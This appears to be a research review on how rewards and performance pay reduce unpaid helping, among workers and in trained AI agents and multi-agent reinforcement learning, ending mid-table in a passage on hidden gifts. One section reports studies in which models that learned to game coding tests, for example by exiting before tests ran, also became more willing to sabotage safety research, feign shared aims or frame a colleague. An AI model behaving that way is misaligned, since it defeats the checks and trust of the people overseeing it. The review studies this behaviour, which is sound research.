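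Groups with larger prizes helped less. In the model, a respondent in a group with longer-serving members had a 52% chance of saying colleagues never refused. Raising the expected prize from about $30 to $63 a week lowered this to 42%, or to 47% after allowing for the prize's interaction with task variety and monitoring. The published version, Drago and Garvey (1998), also found less helping where promotion incentives were strong, but little effect from piece rates or profit-sharing.

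The working version found more helping under piece rates in the longer-serving groups. Drago and Garvey suggest that this happened because colleagues return favours. A higher piece rate makes help worth more to the person who receives it, so workers who expect to stay together for years have more to gain from helping each other. The effect did not hold up as a general finding, so it is best treated as a possibility. The promotion result is firmer, but it is also a correlation, and employers who depend heavily on helping may choose smaller prizes for that reason.

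Contests can also give workers a reason to harm each other. Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2016), in *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, report a call-centre experiment covering more than 6,500 calls to donors. Pay based on relative performance raised productivity compared with a fixed wage, but also led workers to cheat and to sabotage one another. Competitive people may be less helpful even without a contest. Bolino and Grant (2016), in *The Bright Side of Being Prosocial at Work*, review a study in which employees with a stronger desire to benefit others were more helpful at work, but the link was weaker among competitive employees.

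Some bicycle messengers work on individual commission, while others receive hourly or shared pay, which lets researchers compare the three. A messenger on commission earns part of the price of each delivery, so has a reason to take the best deliveries even when a colleague is closer. In *Performance pay and worker cooperation*, Burks, Carpenter and Goette (2009) had 252 messengers in San Francisco and four Swiss cities play a prisoner's dilemma with other messengers. If both players cooperated, they earned $30 each, but a player could earn more by defecting when the partner cooperated. Each messenger chose how to respond if the partner had cooperated and if the partner had not.

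Burks and colleagues call messengers who would defect in both cases egoists. Egoists were 12.5 percentage points more common at firms that paid commission, but the study detected no difference between hourly workers and members of cooperatives that shared revenue. Messengers on commission also agreed less strongly that they tried their best to help other messengers at work.

Selfish people might prefer commission. To check this, Burks and colleagues looked only at messengers with no choice of pay scheme: those in Switzerland, where each city had one kind of firm, and newcomers in San Francisco, who could find work only at commission firms. The gap was still 11.5 points. But all the messengers without commission in this group worked for one firm in Bern, so something else about that firm could explain the gap. The researchers also could not rule out that firms without commission take more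 care to hire cooperative people. The gap did not grow with time in the job, so if commission does make messengers more selfish, it probably does so quickly, perhaps by signalling what behaviour is normal at the firm, rather than by slowly changing their character.

### Employees who share their employer's values

Deckop, Mangel and Cirka (1999), in *Getting more than you pay for*, studied employees in the utility industry and measured value alignment, the degree to which an employee's values match the employer's. Performance pay was associated with less extra-role behaviour (helpful acts outside the formal job) among employees with low value alignment, but not among those with high alignment.

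A stronger taste for helping, the m of the multitask example, would explain why well-aligned employees help more, but not why performance pay leaves their helping unchanged. With k = 0.5, raising the pay rate from 1 to 2 cuts helping by 0.67 both when m is 1 (from 0.67 to 0) and when m is 2 (from 2 to 1.33).

Something else must therefore differ between the two groups. Well-aligned employees may see helping as part of doing the job well, so that it competes less with paid work. Or pay may influence them less, which corresponds to a lower λ in Wang and Huang's model. The second explanation fits Korsgaard (2008), where the prospect of getting something back mattered for citizenship behaviour among people who were not oriented towards others. One of that paper's two studies used a situation to make people more or less oriented towards others, which suggests that sensitivity to returns is not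 entirely a fixed trait.

Researchers cannot randomly assign values to employees, and employees who feel at home in a company may also have better managers or more secure jobs, which could explain the result. Even so, the result is a reason to be wary of averages, because a company could find only a small overall drop in helping when one group of employees had largely stopped.

### How far citizenship behaviour goes unrewarded

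Managers take organisational citizenship behaviour (OCB) into account when they rate job performance, even though Organ's 1988 definition treats it as formally unrewarded. *Individual- and Organizational-Level Consequences of Organizational Citizenship Behaviors* (Podsakoff, Whiting and colleagues, 2009) combined 168 samples covering more than 51,000 people. OCB correlated at 0.60 with ratings of job performance, slightly higher than the 0.52 for task performance.

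Much of this correlation came from studies in which the same person rated both, and a manager who likes an employee may rate everything about that employee highly. When different people provided the two ratings, the correlation fell to 0.32. OCB also had a correlation of 0.77 with the rewards managers recommended, but only 0.26 with the rewards employees actually received. For help directed at other individuals, the correlation with actual rewards was 0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in those rewards, so workers are rewarded only slightly for helping colleagues.

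In 1997, Organ revised his definition of organizational citizenship behaviour (OCB) to performance that supports the social and psychological environment in which people do their tasks. The new definition no longer requires the behaviour to go unrewarded.

Whether OCB helps a person's career is less clear. In *Rewarding Good Citizens* (2006), a survey of 440 people, those who reported doing more for their organisation also reported more promotions, though the relationship depended on gender. Deversi, Kocher and Schwieren had employees of one company play a public goods game and compared their choices with company records. Cooperative employees did not earn more, but they received more recognition and friendship.

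Bergeron and colleagues argue, in an abstract reprinted by Social Science Space (2012), that time spent on organisational citizenship behaviour (OCB) comes at the expense of task performance in organisations that judge people by outcomes. If so, workers who help others can gain little for it and also get less of their own work done. Across studies, Podsakoff and colleagues found that units with more OCB performed better, with a correlation of 0.43. But they also cite research on 116 insurance agencies in which helping among sales agents was associated with lower sales, so employers may sometimes be right to leave helping unpaid.

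### When employers demand or measure helping

An employer who worries about losing unpaid help could start to require it. Employees may then feel pressured to help, which researchers call citizenship pressure. In *Citizenship Under Pressure*, Bolino, Turnley and colleagues (2010) found that employees under more of this pressure reported more job stress, more conflict between work and both family and leisure, and a stronger intention to quit. These associations remained after the researchers controlled for working hours, overload and how much organizational citizenship behavior (OCB) the employees performed, so the extra work alone does not seem to explain the strain.

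Compulsory citizenship behaviour is help that employees feel unable to refuse. In *Organizational citizenship pressure, compulsory citizenship behavior, and work–family conflict*, Liu, Zhao and Sheard (2017) surveyed 312 employees in China three times to examine whether it links citizenship pressure to conflict between work and family. In a meta-analysis, Yildiz and colleagues (2023) found that compulsory citizenship was also more common among employees who felt trusted, felt an obligation to the organisation or had high self-esteem at work. They conclude that positive experiences can cause it, but the causation could also run the other way, since employers may trust people who never say no.

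This research is mostly about how compulsory helping affects the helper. It doesn't settle whether the colleague gets worse help, which an employer would want to know before making helping compulsory.

Measuring help may do less harm than demanding it. Drago and Garvey found, in the working version of their study, that promotion prizes reduced helping less in groups that often met their supervisor to discuss targets. Their explanation is that a supervisor who knows who helped whom can credit the right person. But frequent meetings are a rough proxy for that knowledge. Measurement could also favour help that is easy to see. Bolino and Grant review research in which employees who wanted to make a good impression helped more, and such employees would have little reason to write a careful note that no supervisor reads.

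### What carries over to trained agents

Trained agents do not tire, but helping can compete with rewarded work when they have a tight token limit or a penalty for length. The factory experiment suggests that, under such constraints, a strong reward for the measured part of a job can noticeably reduce work on the unmeasured part, especially when nobody checks it. Without such constraints, the human results are a poor guide to how agents will behave.

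A reward for passing all the tests resembles the bonus in the experiment by Wright and colleagues. An agent gets nothing if it runs out of tokens just before passing the last test, so using tokens to answer a teammate could make it miss the whole reward. On an easy bug, where it would finish with tokens to spare, answering would not affect its reward.

The results on promotion contests apply only if one agent's success lowers another's reward. GRPO compares attempts with each other, but when these are separate attempts by one model at the same problem, they can't help or hinder each other. If a developer instead calculated advantages across teammates working together, helping a teammate would raise the average that the helper's own reward is compared with, much as helping a coworker strengthens a rival in a promotion contest.

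Task rewards might reduce helping most when developers first introduce them. A model without RL resembles the factory worker on a fixed wage, and a model with a lot of RL resembles the worker already on piece rates, whose quality hardly changed when the bonus arrived. This analogy may well fail, because workers eventually reach their top speed, whereas repeated RL updates can keep lowering the probability of any act that reduces reward.

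An employee on piece rates can still hope that a manager will notice a favour and that it will help their career, and friendly colleagues may return it. An agent trained on tests alone has no close equivalent to a career, so it has even less reason to help than most of the workers in these studies. Returned favours could matter for agents too, but only if they meet the same partners repeatedly during training and can recognise them.

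Employees' views about fairness affect how they respond to performance pay. In a meta-analysis, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that employees' judgements of procedural fairness partly explained the relationship between performance pay and contextual performance, which includes OCB. Some of the change in helping after a new pay scheme may therefore be a response to how managers introduced it. Fairness judgements have no obvious counterpart in an RL update, so there is no reason to expect that part of the change in a trained model. The meta-analysis also found that the relationship between performance pay and job performance varied with national culture and with how researchers measured the pay scheme.

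AI researchers can avoid the problem of selection because a developer can give copies of the same model different rewards. By contrast, Burks and colleagues point out that no messenger company would let researchers assign its workers to pay schemes at random.

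## Whether rewards weaken the motive to help

To test whether a reward has weakened the wish to help or only drawn effort elsewhere, psychologists measure how much people do an activity without a reward, reward it for a while, then stop the reward and measure again. A control group goes through the same stages but is never rewarded. If the previously rewarded group then does less than the control group, psychologists usually conclude that the reward lowered m, the taste for the activity in the multitask model.

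### Rewards for enjoyable tasks

The psychologist Edward Deci published the first experiments of this kind in 1971. Students worked on puzzles, and Deci measured how long they continued when left alone and free to do something else. In 1999 Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments on rewards and motivation. A reward just for taking part lowered later unpaid activity by 0.40 standard deviations, a reward for finishing lowered it by 0.36, and a reward for doing well lowered it by 0.28. Praise raised it by 0.33.

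Judy Cameron and David Pierce reviewed much of the same literature in 1994 and found that rewards did little harm. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, called that analysis seriously flawed. Cameron, Banko and Pierce, in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, answered with another meta-analysis, which separated dull tasks from interesting ones. Rewards increased later activity on dull tasks. On interesting tasks, a prize promised in advance did harm if it depended only loosely on how well people performed, but not if it depended closely.

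The two camps agree that promising people a prize for merely taking part in something they enjoy tends to reduce their interest, and that praising them tends to increase it. They disagree about rewards for good performance, which are the kind most like a score for passing tests.

Doing a puzzle for fun is also quite different from helping a colleague. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, describe a closer case, an experiment by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello with children under two. The children eagerly fetched objects that an adult could not reach. After they received a toy for helping, their rate of helping fell by 40%.

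### A fine for late parents

The best-known field experiment used a penalty instead of a reward. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind whenever parents came late. They counted late pick-ups for four weeks. Six centres, chosen at random, then began to charge 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The fine was less than a babysitter earned in an hour, and it went to the owner, not the teacher who stayed. After 12 weeks the centres cancelled it.

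These are the average numbers of late pick-ups per centre per week:

| | Before the fine | First four weeks of the fine | Last four weeks of the fine | Four weeks after it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 19.5 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 8.3 |

Parents' lateness more than doubled and stayed high after the fine was removed. The parents seem to have lost a motive to be on time. They had once felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, but the fine apparently led them to see the extra time as a service they were buying, and they still saw it that way when it was free.

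Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't involve a change in motive. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents couldn't know what would happen if they were late too often. The owner might have excluded their child, for example. Parents could infer from the small fine that nothing worse was coming, and they still had this information after the fine ended. Both explanations predict that lateness persists after the fine is withdrawn, so its persistence doesn't show which one is right.

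A follow-up gives some support to the second explanation. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment in ten centres and kept records for each family. Lateness again rose under the fine, and rose further when the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who had already been late most often. Those families may have cared least about the teachers, and so had the least concern to lose, but they may instead have had longer journeys from work.

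Fines for late parents don't always backfire. In a survey that asked people to imagine the day-care situation, respondents said they would be late less often under a fine, and went back to their earlier answers once it ended. They might respond differently to a real fine. A French city that fined real parents didn't see the Haifa result either. It had consulted parents about the fine, justified it by the trouble that lateness caused staff, and set it according to the length of the delay and the family's income. It could also exclude a child as a last resort, so parents had no reason to think the fine was the most severe penalty.

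### What people infer from an incentive

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes surveyed 50 economic experiments and found four ways in which an incentive can weaken the motive to help. Some experiments fit more than one of the four.

- An incentive can reveal something about whoever introduced it, for example that an employer is selfish or doesn't trust the staff (29% of the experiments).
- It can change the frame, making a situation look like a market in which people look after themselves (49%).
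- It can make people feel controlled, so that helping no longer feels like their own choice (25%).
- It can change which values people learn over time (18%).

The first three effects may disappear when the incentive is removed. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes compare them to eating more pasta while living in Italy and going back to potatoes at home, and the fourth to coming home with a lasting taste for pasta. They treat an effect that continues after the incentive ends as a sign of a learned preference, but accept that other explanations are usually possible, as in Haifa.

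They also give a formula for the strength of the motive. If a person's unpaid motive is λ₀, then under an incentive of size s it becomes

λ₀ · (1 + λ_c + λ_m · s),

where λ_c is the effect of having any incentive at all and λ_m the further effect of each unit. Negative values mean crowding out. Positive values mean that the incentive strengthens the motive, which economists call crowding in.

Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala had 192 German students play a public goods game, in some rounds with a bonus for whoever contributed most. With no bonus, a purely selfish player would have contributed 25 units, but the students contributed 37. With a large bonus, a selfish player would have contributed 50, and the students contributed 53, which is not significantly more. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes used these results and those for a smaller bonus to estimate both effects. They estimate that the mere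 existence of a bonus removed 21% of the students' extra giving, and that each further unit of bonus raised contributions by 0.31 units, compared with the 0.42 expected of selfish players. Total contributions still went up, so a rise in helping under a reward doesn't show that the motive to help is intact.

In 31% of the experiments, incentives strengthened social motives. Villagers in rural Colombia played a game about sharing a natural resource. With no penalty, they took 44% less than selfish players would have. With a small fine, they took 55% less than selfish players would have under the same fine. The fine may have reminded them of what they owed each other. Penalties can also strengthen cooperation when players spend some of their own money to fine those who contribute nothing.

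### How common lasting damage is

Among workplace studies, *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (2024) comes closest to the withdrawal design. It reports eight laboratory gift-exchange experiments, in which an employer offers a wage and the worker chooses how much costly effort to give in return. Incentive contracts reduced voluntary cooperation, even after the experimenters removed the incentives.

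Results outside the laboratory are less consistent. In one field experiment, *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior* (2024), students collected donations for charity. Those on low pay collected less than those with no incentive, and those with a non-monetary incentive collected the most. The students knew that the researchers were paying, so they can't have held back to save the charity money. But *Incentives for prosocial activities*, a review by IZA World of Labor, concludes that incentives often do increase helpful behaviour, and that a bigger worry in many settings is effort substitution, where people switch from one good cause to another. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) also reports mixed results from studies of payments to landowners for conservation.

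Irsova's meta-analysis of financial incentives and performance found that, after correction for publication bias (journals' preference for striking results), the effects were zero or tiny in field experiments and weak even in the laboratory. This fits poorly with the 16% rise in output at the Chinese factories. An average near zero could mean that money does little, or that it motivates people about as much as it puts them off. In both cases, the extent of publication bias is a reason to treat dramatic single results, including the day-care fine, with caution.

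The human evidence shows that rewards can leave people less willing to help after the rewards stop, but it doesn't show that they usually do. The effect seems to depend a lot on how people interpret the reward.

### What could correspond to this in a trained model

An RL update cannot make a model feel controlled. In a set-up like GRPO, the numerical reward is not part of the model's input, so the update gives the model no evidence that its developer is selfish or distrustful. A prompt can provide such evidence. If an operator writes in the prompt that an agent will earn a bonus for each answered question, a model trained on human writing may respond much as people do in that writing. Deleting the sentence removes the effect, because the weights have not changed. Training is closer to the fourth mechanism, in which incentives change what people learn to value.

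Crowding out can also happen without hurt feelings. *Review of behavioral economics models of the altruistic crowding‐out effect* (Bruers, 2024) covers about a dozen models in which people who maximise expected utility help less when they are paid.

The clearest evidence that a narrow reward can change a model's wider behavior comes from research on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on coding tasks with scoring that could be fooled. Models that learned to cheat also became more willing to sabotage safety research, work with malicious actors and pretend to share their developers' aims. The researchers then tried inoculation prompting, which meant adding a line to the training prompt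 saying that such cheating was acceptable. The models still cheated, but the wider misconduct mostly did not appear.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found the same pattern with a different model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so it could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before any test ran. After RL, they tested it in unrelated situations. In one, it was a trading assistant that could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. Models that had learned to cheat scored worse across these tests, while models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about as well as models that never learned to cheat.

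One of the researchers' controls matters more for unrewarded cooperation than the cheating itself. They trained some copies of the model on a version of the same environment with the loopholes closed, and these copies did not become more misaligned. RL on test results was therefore not enough to make the model behave badly towards others. It had to be rewarded for something it had already learned to associate with bad conduct. However, the training lasted only 24 steps, and the checks covered active harm, so they could have missed an agent that would never frame a colleague but would leave the colleague's question unanswered.

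Jose and Stastny then tried to change the model's view of cheating before RL. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterward, the model described reward hacking favorably, even when challenged. Yet after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. The documents had already made it somewhat worse on one check before RL, but the difference was still significant without that check. A developer who asks a model how much it values teamwork may therefore learn little about how later training will change its behavior.

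Inoculation prompts do not always help. Jose and Stastny note that a replication by Satvik Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable improvement in the models it tested.

If the framing effect extends to helping, the instructions that accompany a task reward could matter as much as the reward. Suppose a prompt tells the coding agent to support its teammates, but the agent scores higher when it ignores them. Training then reinforces disobeying an instruction, which resembles reward hacking and might spread to other situations. If the prompt instead says that only the tests count on this task, ignoring teammates breaks no instruction, and the habit might not spread. This is a guess from related results, since the reward-hacking experiments did not measure ordinary help.

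### Rewarding help and then stopping

A direct test would adapt the withdrawal design to training. It would start with two copies of a model that already answers, say, 60% of its teammates' questions. One copy would train on the task reward alone. The other would get the same training, plus a bonus for each useful answer during the middle third. After each third, the researchers would test both copies on unfamiliar tasks where answering has no downside and no score is mentioned.

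The odds formulas do not predict crowding out. If the bonus raised the rate of answering to 95% and answering did not reduce the task reward, later training on that reward would not lower the rate. A KL penalty tied to the original model would slowly pull it back towards 60%. If answering slightly reduced the task reward, a copy that had received the bonus and one that had not would both answer less over time, but the first would start from a higher rate and should not fall below the second. If it did, the cause would have to be something these formulas leave out.

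Even that result could have a simpler cause. If the prompt mentioned the bonus while it was available, the model might have learned to answer only when a prompt offers a bonus. Some copies should therefore receive the bonus without any mention of it in the prompt. Others should receive a bonus for something irrelevant, such as starting each message with a date, to show whether any extra reward has the same effect.

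Two prompts could also offer the same bonus for answering but describe answering differently, one as a paid service and the other as part of being a good teammate. If the two copies behaved differently after the bonus ended, the cause would be the meaning the prompt gave the reward.

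## Experiments with learning agents in simulated worlds

In a simulated world, researchers can choose every agent's reward and record everything the agent does. The agents usually begin by acting at random and learn everything from reward, so they have no existing habit of helping that training could remove. The experiments mostly show when agents learn to cooperate, though some also show how training affects helpful acts that agents first perform by chance.

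### Competing for apples and hunting together

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studied pairs of agents in which each agent learned to maximise its own reward. In a sequential social dilemma, cooperating takes many steps, so agents have to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to.

In the Gathering game, two agents collect apples worth one point each. Either agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Firing earns no points, but removing the other agent leaves the shooter alone with the apples. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples were scarce and less where they were plentiful. Most differences in aggression appeared early in training. When further learning changed how often agents fired, it almost always made them fire more.

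In Wolfpack, two agents hunt prey and get more reward if both are close by when one of them catches it. Larger neural networks made agents less cooperative in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples without attacking, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. Larger networks made the harder behaviour easier to learn, whether or not it was cooperative. A useful handoff is more like hunting together, because the agent has to work out what its teammate needs. An agent might therefore fail to learn it even when it would be rewarded.

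### The Cleanup game

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, introduced a game called Cleanup. Five agents earn one point for each apple they eat. The apples grow in a field watered by a separate river. Waste builds up in the river, slowing apple growth and stopping it once waste covers 40% of the river. Agents can remove waste, but they earn no points for this and have to leave the field to do it. Each game starts with the river too dirty for apples to grow, so no agent can score until some of the waste is removed.

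Suppose a minute of cleaning makes ten more apples grow, and the cleaner could have eaten four apples in that minute. If all five agents share the new apples equally, the cleaner gets two and ends up two worse off, while the other four gain eight in total. A public goods game has the same structure.

Hughes and colleagues tested whether Cleanup has this structure by removing some agents' ability to clean and giving the others a small group reward for cooperating. An agent earned more by staying in the field as long as enough others cleaned.

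Agents that were rewarded only for their own apples failed to reach an outcome that was good for the group. Hughes and colleagues say such games are hard because several agents have to learn compatible roles at once, and each has to connect an immediate loss with a much later benefit. The reward may also reinforce waiting in the field instead of cleaning, because when an agent cleans by chance early in training, the resulting apples go to whoever is already in the field.

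### Agents that care about others' rewards

Hughes and colleagues then gave the agents a dislike of inequality. Each agent i learned from

U_i = r_i − α·E_i − β·G_i,

where r_i is its own reward, E_i is how far other agents are ahead of it on average, and G_i is how far it is ahead of them. Agents that are behind count as zero in E_i, and agents that are ahead count as zero in G_i. The researchers compare the two penalties to envy and guilt. If an agent and two others have each eaten ten apples while two cleaners have eaten none, G_i is (0 + 0 + 10 + 10)/4 = 5, and the agent loses 5β. In the game itself, the comparison used a running total of recent rewards.

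In Cleanup, when all five agents in a group were guilty, two consistently removed large amounts of waste, and the group collected many more apples. The benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the guilt penalty. This suggests that guilt helps by penalising free-riding straight away, long before the dirty river reduces the harvest. Envy didn't help, because it gave agents a reason to fine those who were ahead, which the game allowed, but fining them didn't remove any waste. Guilty agents were also easy to exploit, so guilt only worked when most of the group had the penalty.

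Later experiments have tried other social preferences, which are terms in an agent's reward that depend on how other agents are doing. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2022), Wei, Ogura and colleagues combined a concern for others' rewards, which encouraged agents to contribute to the public good, with a concern for equality, which encouraged them to do so mutually.

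These methods usually let each agent see the others' rewards, which real agents from different companies could not do. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent instead learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then uses what it has learned to estimate other agents' rewards from what it sees them do. For example, an agent that has learned that apples are worth one point can infer that another agent earns a point when it eats one.

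In one of their games, Escape Room, the only way to help without being rewarded is to pull a lever. With five agents, at least three must pull it at the same moment, each losing 1 point, to open a door. The other two can then leave and earn 10 points each, so the best group total is 20 − 3 = 17. Agents that learned only from their own reward never learned to pull the lever. Some agents with social preferences reached the best total, even though they had to estimate the others' rewards.

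In Cleanup, agents without social preferences again rarely cleaned. The most productive group of five collected 1,530 apples per game. Its agents saw one another's true rewards and gained whenever the others did well. But the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and one of them earned nothing throughout training. The richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. Agents in another group estimated one another's rewards, disliked inequality and took expected future rewards into account. They collected about 12% fewer apples but split both the cleaning and the apples about equally.

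Splitting upkeep unevenly may be efficient, and it need not be unfair to software agents. But it makes a team fragile, because upkeep depends on one or two members. It also means that a team's total output can stay high when most of its agents have stopped helping.

Small changes in the setting can stop these preferences from working. When Mohamed and colleagues limited each agent's view to the area around it, the inequality-averse design failed, while a benevolent one continued to work. Results also conflict for Harvest, a game in which agents must leave some apples uneaten so that more will grow. Hughes and colleagues found that envy improved the outcome, although the group lost heavily to fines. In the 2026 version of the game, inequality-averse agents that saw one another's true rewards either almost stopped harvesting or fired at each other, and ended with a collective score of −1,935.

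Agents with social preferences are rewarded for helping during training, because the designer has added that reward. These experiments therefore support the view that task rewards alone are not enough to produce cooperation in such games. They don't show that agents will help without any reward for it.

### Partners who can respond

Cooperation can also emerge when each agent cares only about its own reward, provided that helping now affects what the agent earns later. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, worked out when this happens. They used a donation game in which a player can pay c to give the other player a larger benefit b. If the players meet once, defecting is the only stable choice. If they meet repeatedly, learners can settle on a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates after rounds in which both players made the same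 choice and defects after the others. It is stable when

γ > c/(b − c),

where γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a player values the next round relative to the current one. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, γ must exceed 0.5. With a benefit of 1.5, it would have to exceed 2, which is impossible.

Reputation can also sustain cooperation among strangers. Under a simple rule in which cooperating earns a good reputation and defecting a bad one, helping those with good reputations is stable when γq > c/b, where q is the probability that a player can see its partner's reputation. If a helper gives up a third of what the recipient gains (c/b = 1/3), reputation can't sustain cooperation among agents that recognise a partner's reputation less than a third of the time. Reputation would also do little to encourage anonymous help, such as writing an unsigned design note, because readers wouldn't know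 whom to credit.

Upkeep can pay for itself if neglect hurts soon enough. Geng and colleagues also analysed a public goods game in which each defector makes the shared environment more likely to deteriorate, and only full cooperation restores it. Contributions are multiplied by r_A in the good state and by r_B in the bad one. Full cooperation is stable in groups of k players if

k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B),

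provided that γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1. With multipliers of 3 and 1.5 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 4.35, so a group of four can sustain cooperation but a group of five cannot.

In both of the games that Leibo and colleagues studied, agents that valued future rewards more were quicker to defect. In Gathering, removing a rival takes time and brings rewards only afterwards, so patient agents had more reason to attack. Patience makes agents cooperate only when the later consequences of cooperating are good for them.

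The choice of training partners also affects whether agents cooperate. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had, and they learned to cooperate. When they trained only against other learners, or were told whom they were playing, they ended in mutual defection.

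Weis and colleagues traced this in steps. Training with varied partners, an agent learned to work out during a game what its partner was doing and to adapt. A second agent could exploit this by rewarding and punishing the first until it cooperated on unfair terms. When two agents that could exploit others this way played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperating, and training reinforced the result. Agents that were told whom they faced did not need to work out what their partners were doing, so the process never started.

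Developers who train a model only with copies of itself may therefore get less cooperation than those who vary its partners. However, the networks in this experiment were small, and the game gave each player a hundred chances to respond, whereas an engineer who reads an agent's design note a month later cannot reward the agent for writing it.

### Team rewards and lazy agents

A team reward gives every agent a reason to clean the river, but it also brings the problem of credit assignment.

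Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) describe the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. For example, a two-player football team might be rewarded for the number of goals it scores, and one player might improve first. The team usually does worse when the weaker player shoots than when the stronger one does, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never gets the practice it needs. In their experiments, a single controller for both agents learned policies in which one agent was active and the other did little.

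Agents that learn separately from a team reward have a related problem, because the reward also depends on what their teammates do. If one agent stands still while its teammate scores, training reinforces standing still. Training may also discourage a helpful act if the teammate then makes a mistake. The more agents there are, the less the reward depends on what any one of them did.

Value decomposition is one remedy. Each agent i has a network that estimates a value Q_i for each possible action, given what the agent has seen. Training adjusts these networks so that Q₁ + Q₂ + … matches the team's result. Each agent can then act alone by choosing the action with the highest Q_i. In two-player maze tasks, Sunehag and colleagues found that this worked much better than a single controller or separate learners. Using the same network for every agent also helped prevent laziness, because what one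 agent learned was available to the others.

Adding up agents' separate values can misestimate the team's reward when one agent's help makes another's unnecessary. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) analyses a game in which two agents each decide whether to repair a broken component. Suppose the system works if either component does, each repair reduces the team's reward by 1, and a system failure reduces it by 10. The table gives the team's actual reward and the closest estimate that a sum of two separate values can produce if all four outcomes count equally.

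| | Agent 2 does nothing | Agent 2 repairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 does nothing** | −10 (estimate −7.5) | −1 (estimate −3.5) |
| **Agent 1 repairs** | −1 (estimate −3.5) | −2 (estimate 0.5) |

One repair would be enough, but according to the estimates the best choice is for both agents to repair, so value decomposition produces too much help here. The equivalent in a software team would be two agents writing the same documentation.

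### Difference rewards

A difference reward measures an agent's own effect on the team's result. It is the team's result minus the result the team would have had if the agent had done nothing.

Suppose five agents play a version of Cleanup. One cleans, three eat 30 apples each, and one stands idle, so the team collects 90 apples. Without the cleaner, the team would have collected 15. If one of the eaters had done nothing, the other two would have eaten most of its share, and the team would have collected 80.

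| Agent | Individual reward | Team reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | 0 | 90 | 90 − 15 = 75 |
| Each eater | 30 | 90 | 90 − 80 = 10 |
| Idle agent | 0 | 90 | 90 − 90 = 0 |

The cleaner gets the same individual reward as the idle agent, and all agents get the same team reward. Only the difference reward shows that the cleaner contributed most.

Finding out what would have happened otherwise is difficult. Sunehag and colleagues note that difference rewards can be impractical because they require knowledge of the state of the whole system. A simulator can replay a game without the cleaner, but to calculate the value of a design note in the same way, a developer would have to rerun the later work without it, perhaps many times, because agents don't act identically in every run.

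A difference reward also depends on how teammates use the help. If a teammate ignores a note, the difference reward for writing it is zero, however good the note is. Early in training, before teammates have learned to use help, even an accurate difference reward may give agents little reason to provide it.

### Hidden gifts

In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2026) tested whether agents would learn a free act of help when a team reward depended on it. They named their task after Manitokan, a practice in which Indigenous peoples of the North American plains leave goods for others to use.

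Two agents move around a four-by-four grid. Each has its own locked door, but there is only one key. An agent that opens its door earns 0.5. If both doors are open, each agent earns a further 1.0 and the game ends. For that to happen, the first agent to use the key must drop it so that the other can pick it up. The first agent no longer needs the key by then, so it loses only a moment by dropping it. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, and an agent that finds the key cannot tell whether anyone has held it before. This is why Malenfant and Richards call the drop a hidden gift.

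They tested nine learning methods, most of them designed for teams. For each method, they ran 10 simulations, each with 32 parallel copies of the environment and 10,000 games per copy. All the agents had some memory of earlier steps. With every method, both doors ended up open less often than when agents acted at random.

| Method | How it works | Key dropping by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
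| VDN, QMIX, QTRAN | Split the team's value among the agents | Zero |
| MAVEN | Splits the team's value and explores more widely | Zero |
| MAPPO | Uses one shared estimate of how well the team is doing | Close to zero |
| SAF | Lets agents exchange learned signals | Close to zero |
| COMA | Compares each action with the agent's alternatives | Very low |
| Policy gradient | Trains each agent separately | Very low |
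| IPPO | Trains each agent separately and limits the size of updates | Rose in one agent as it fell in the other |

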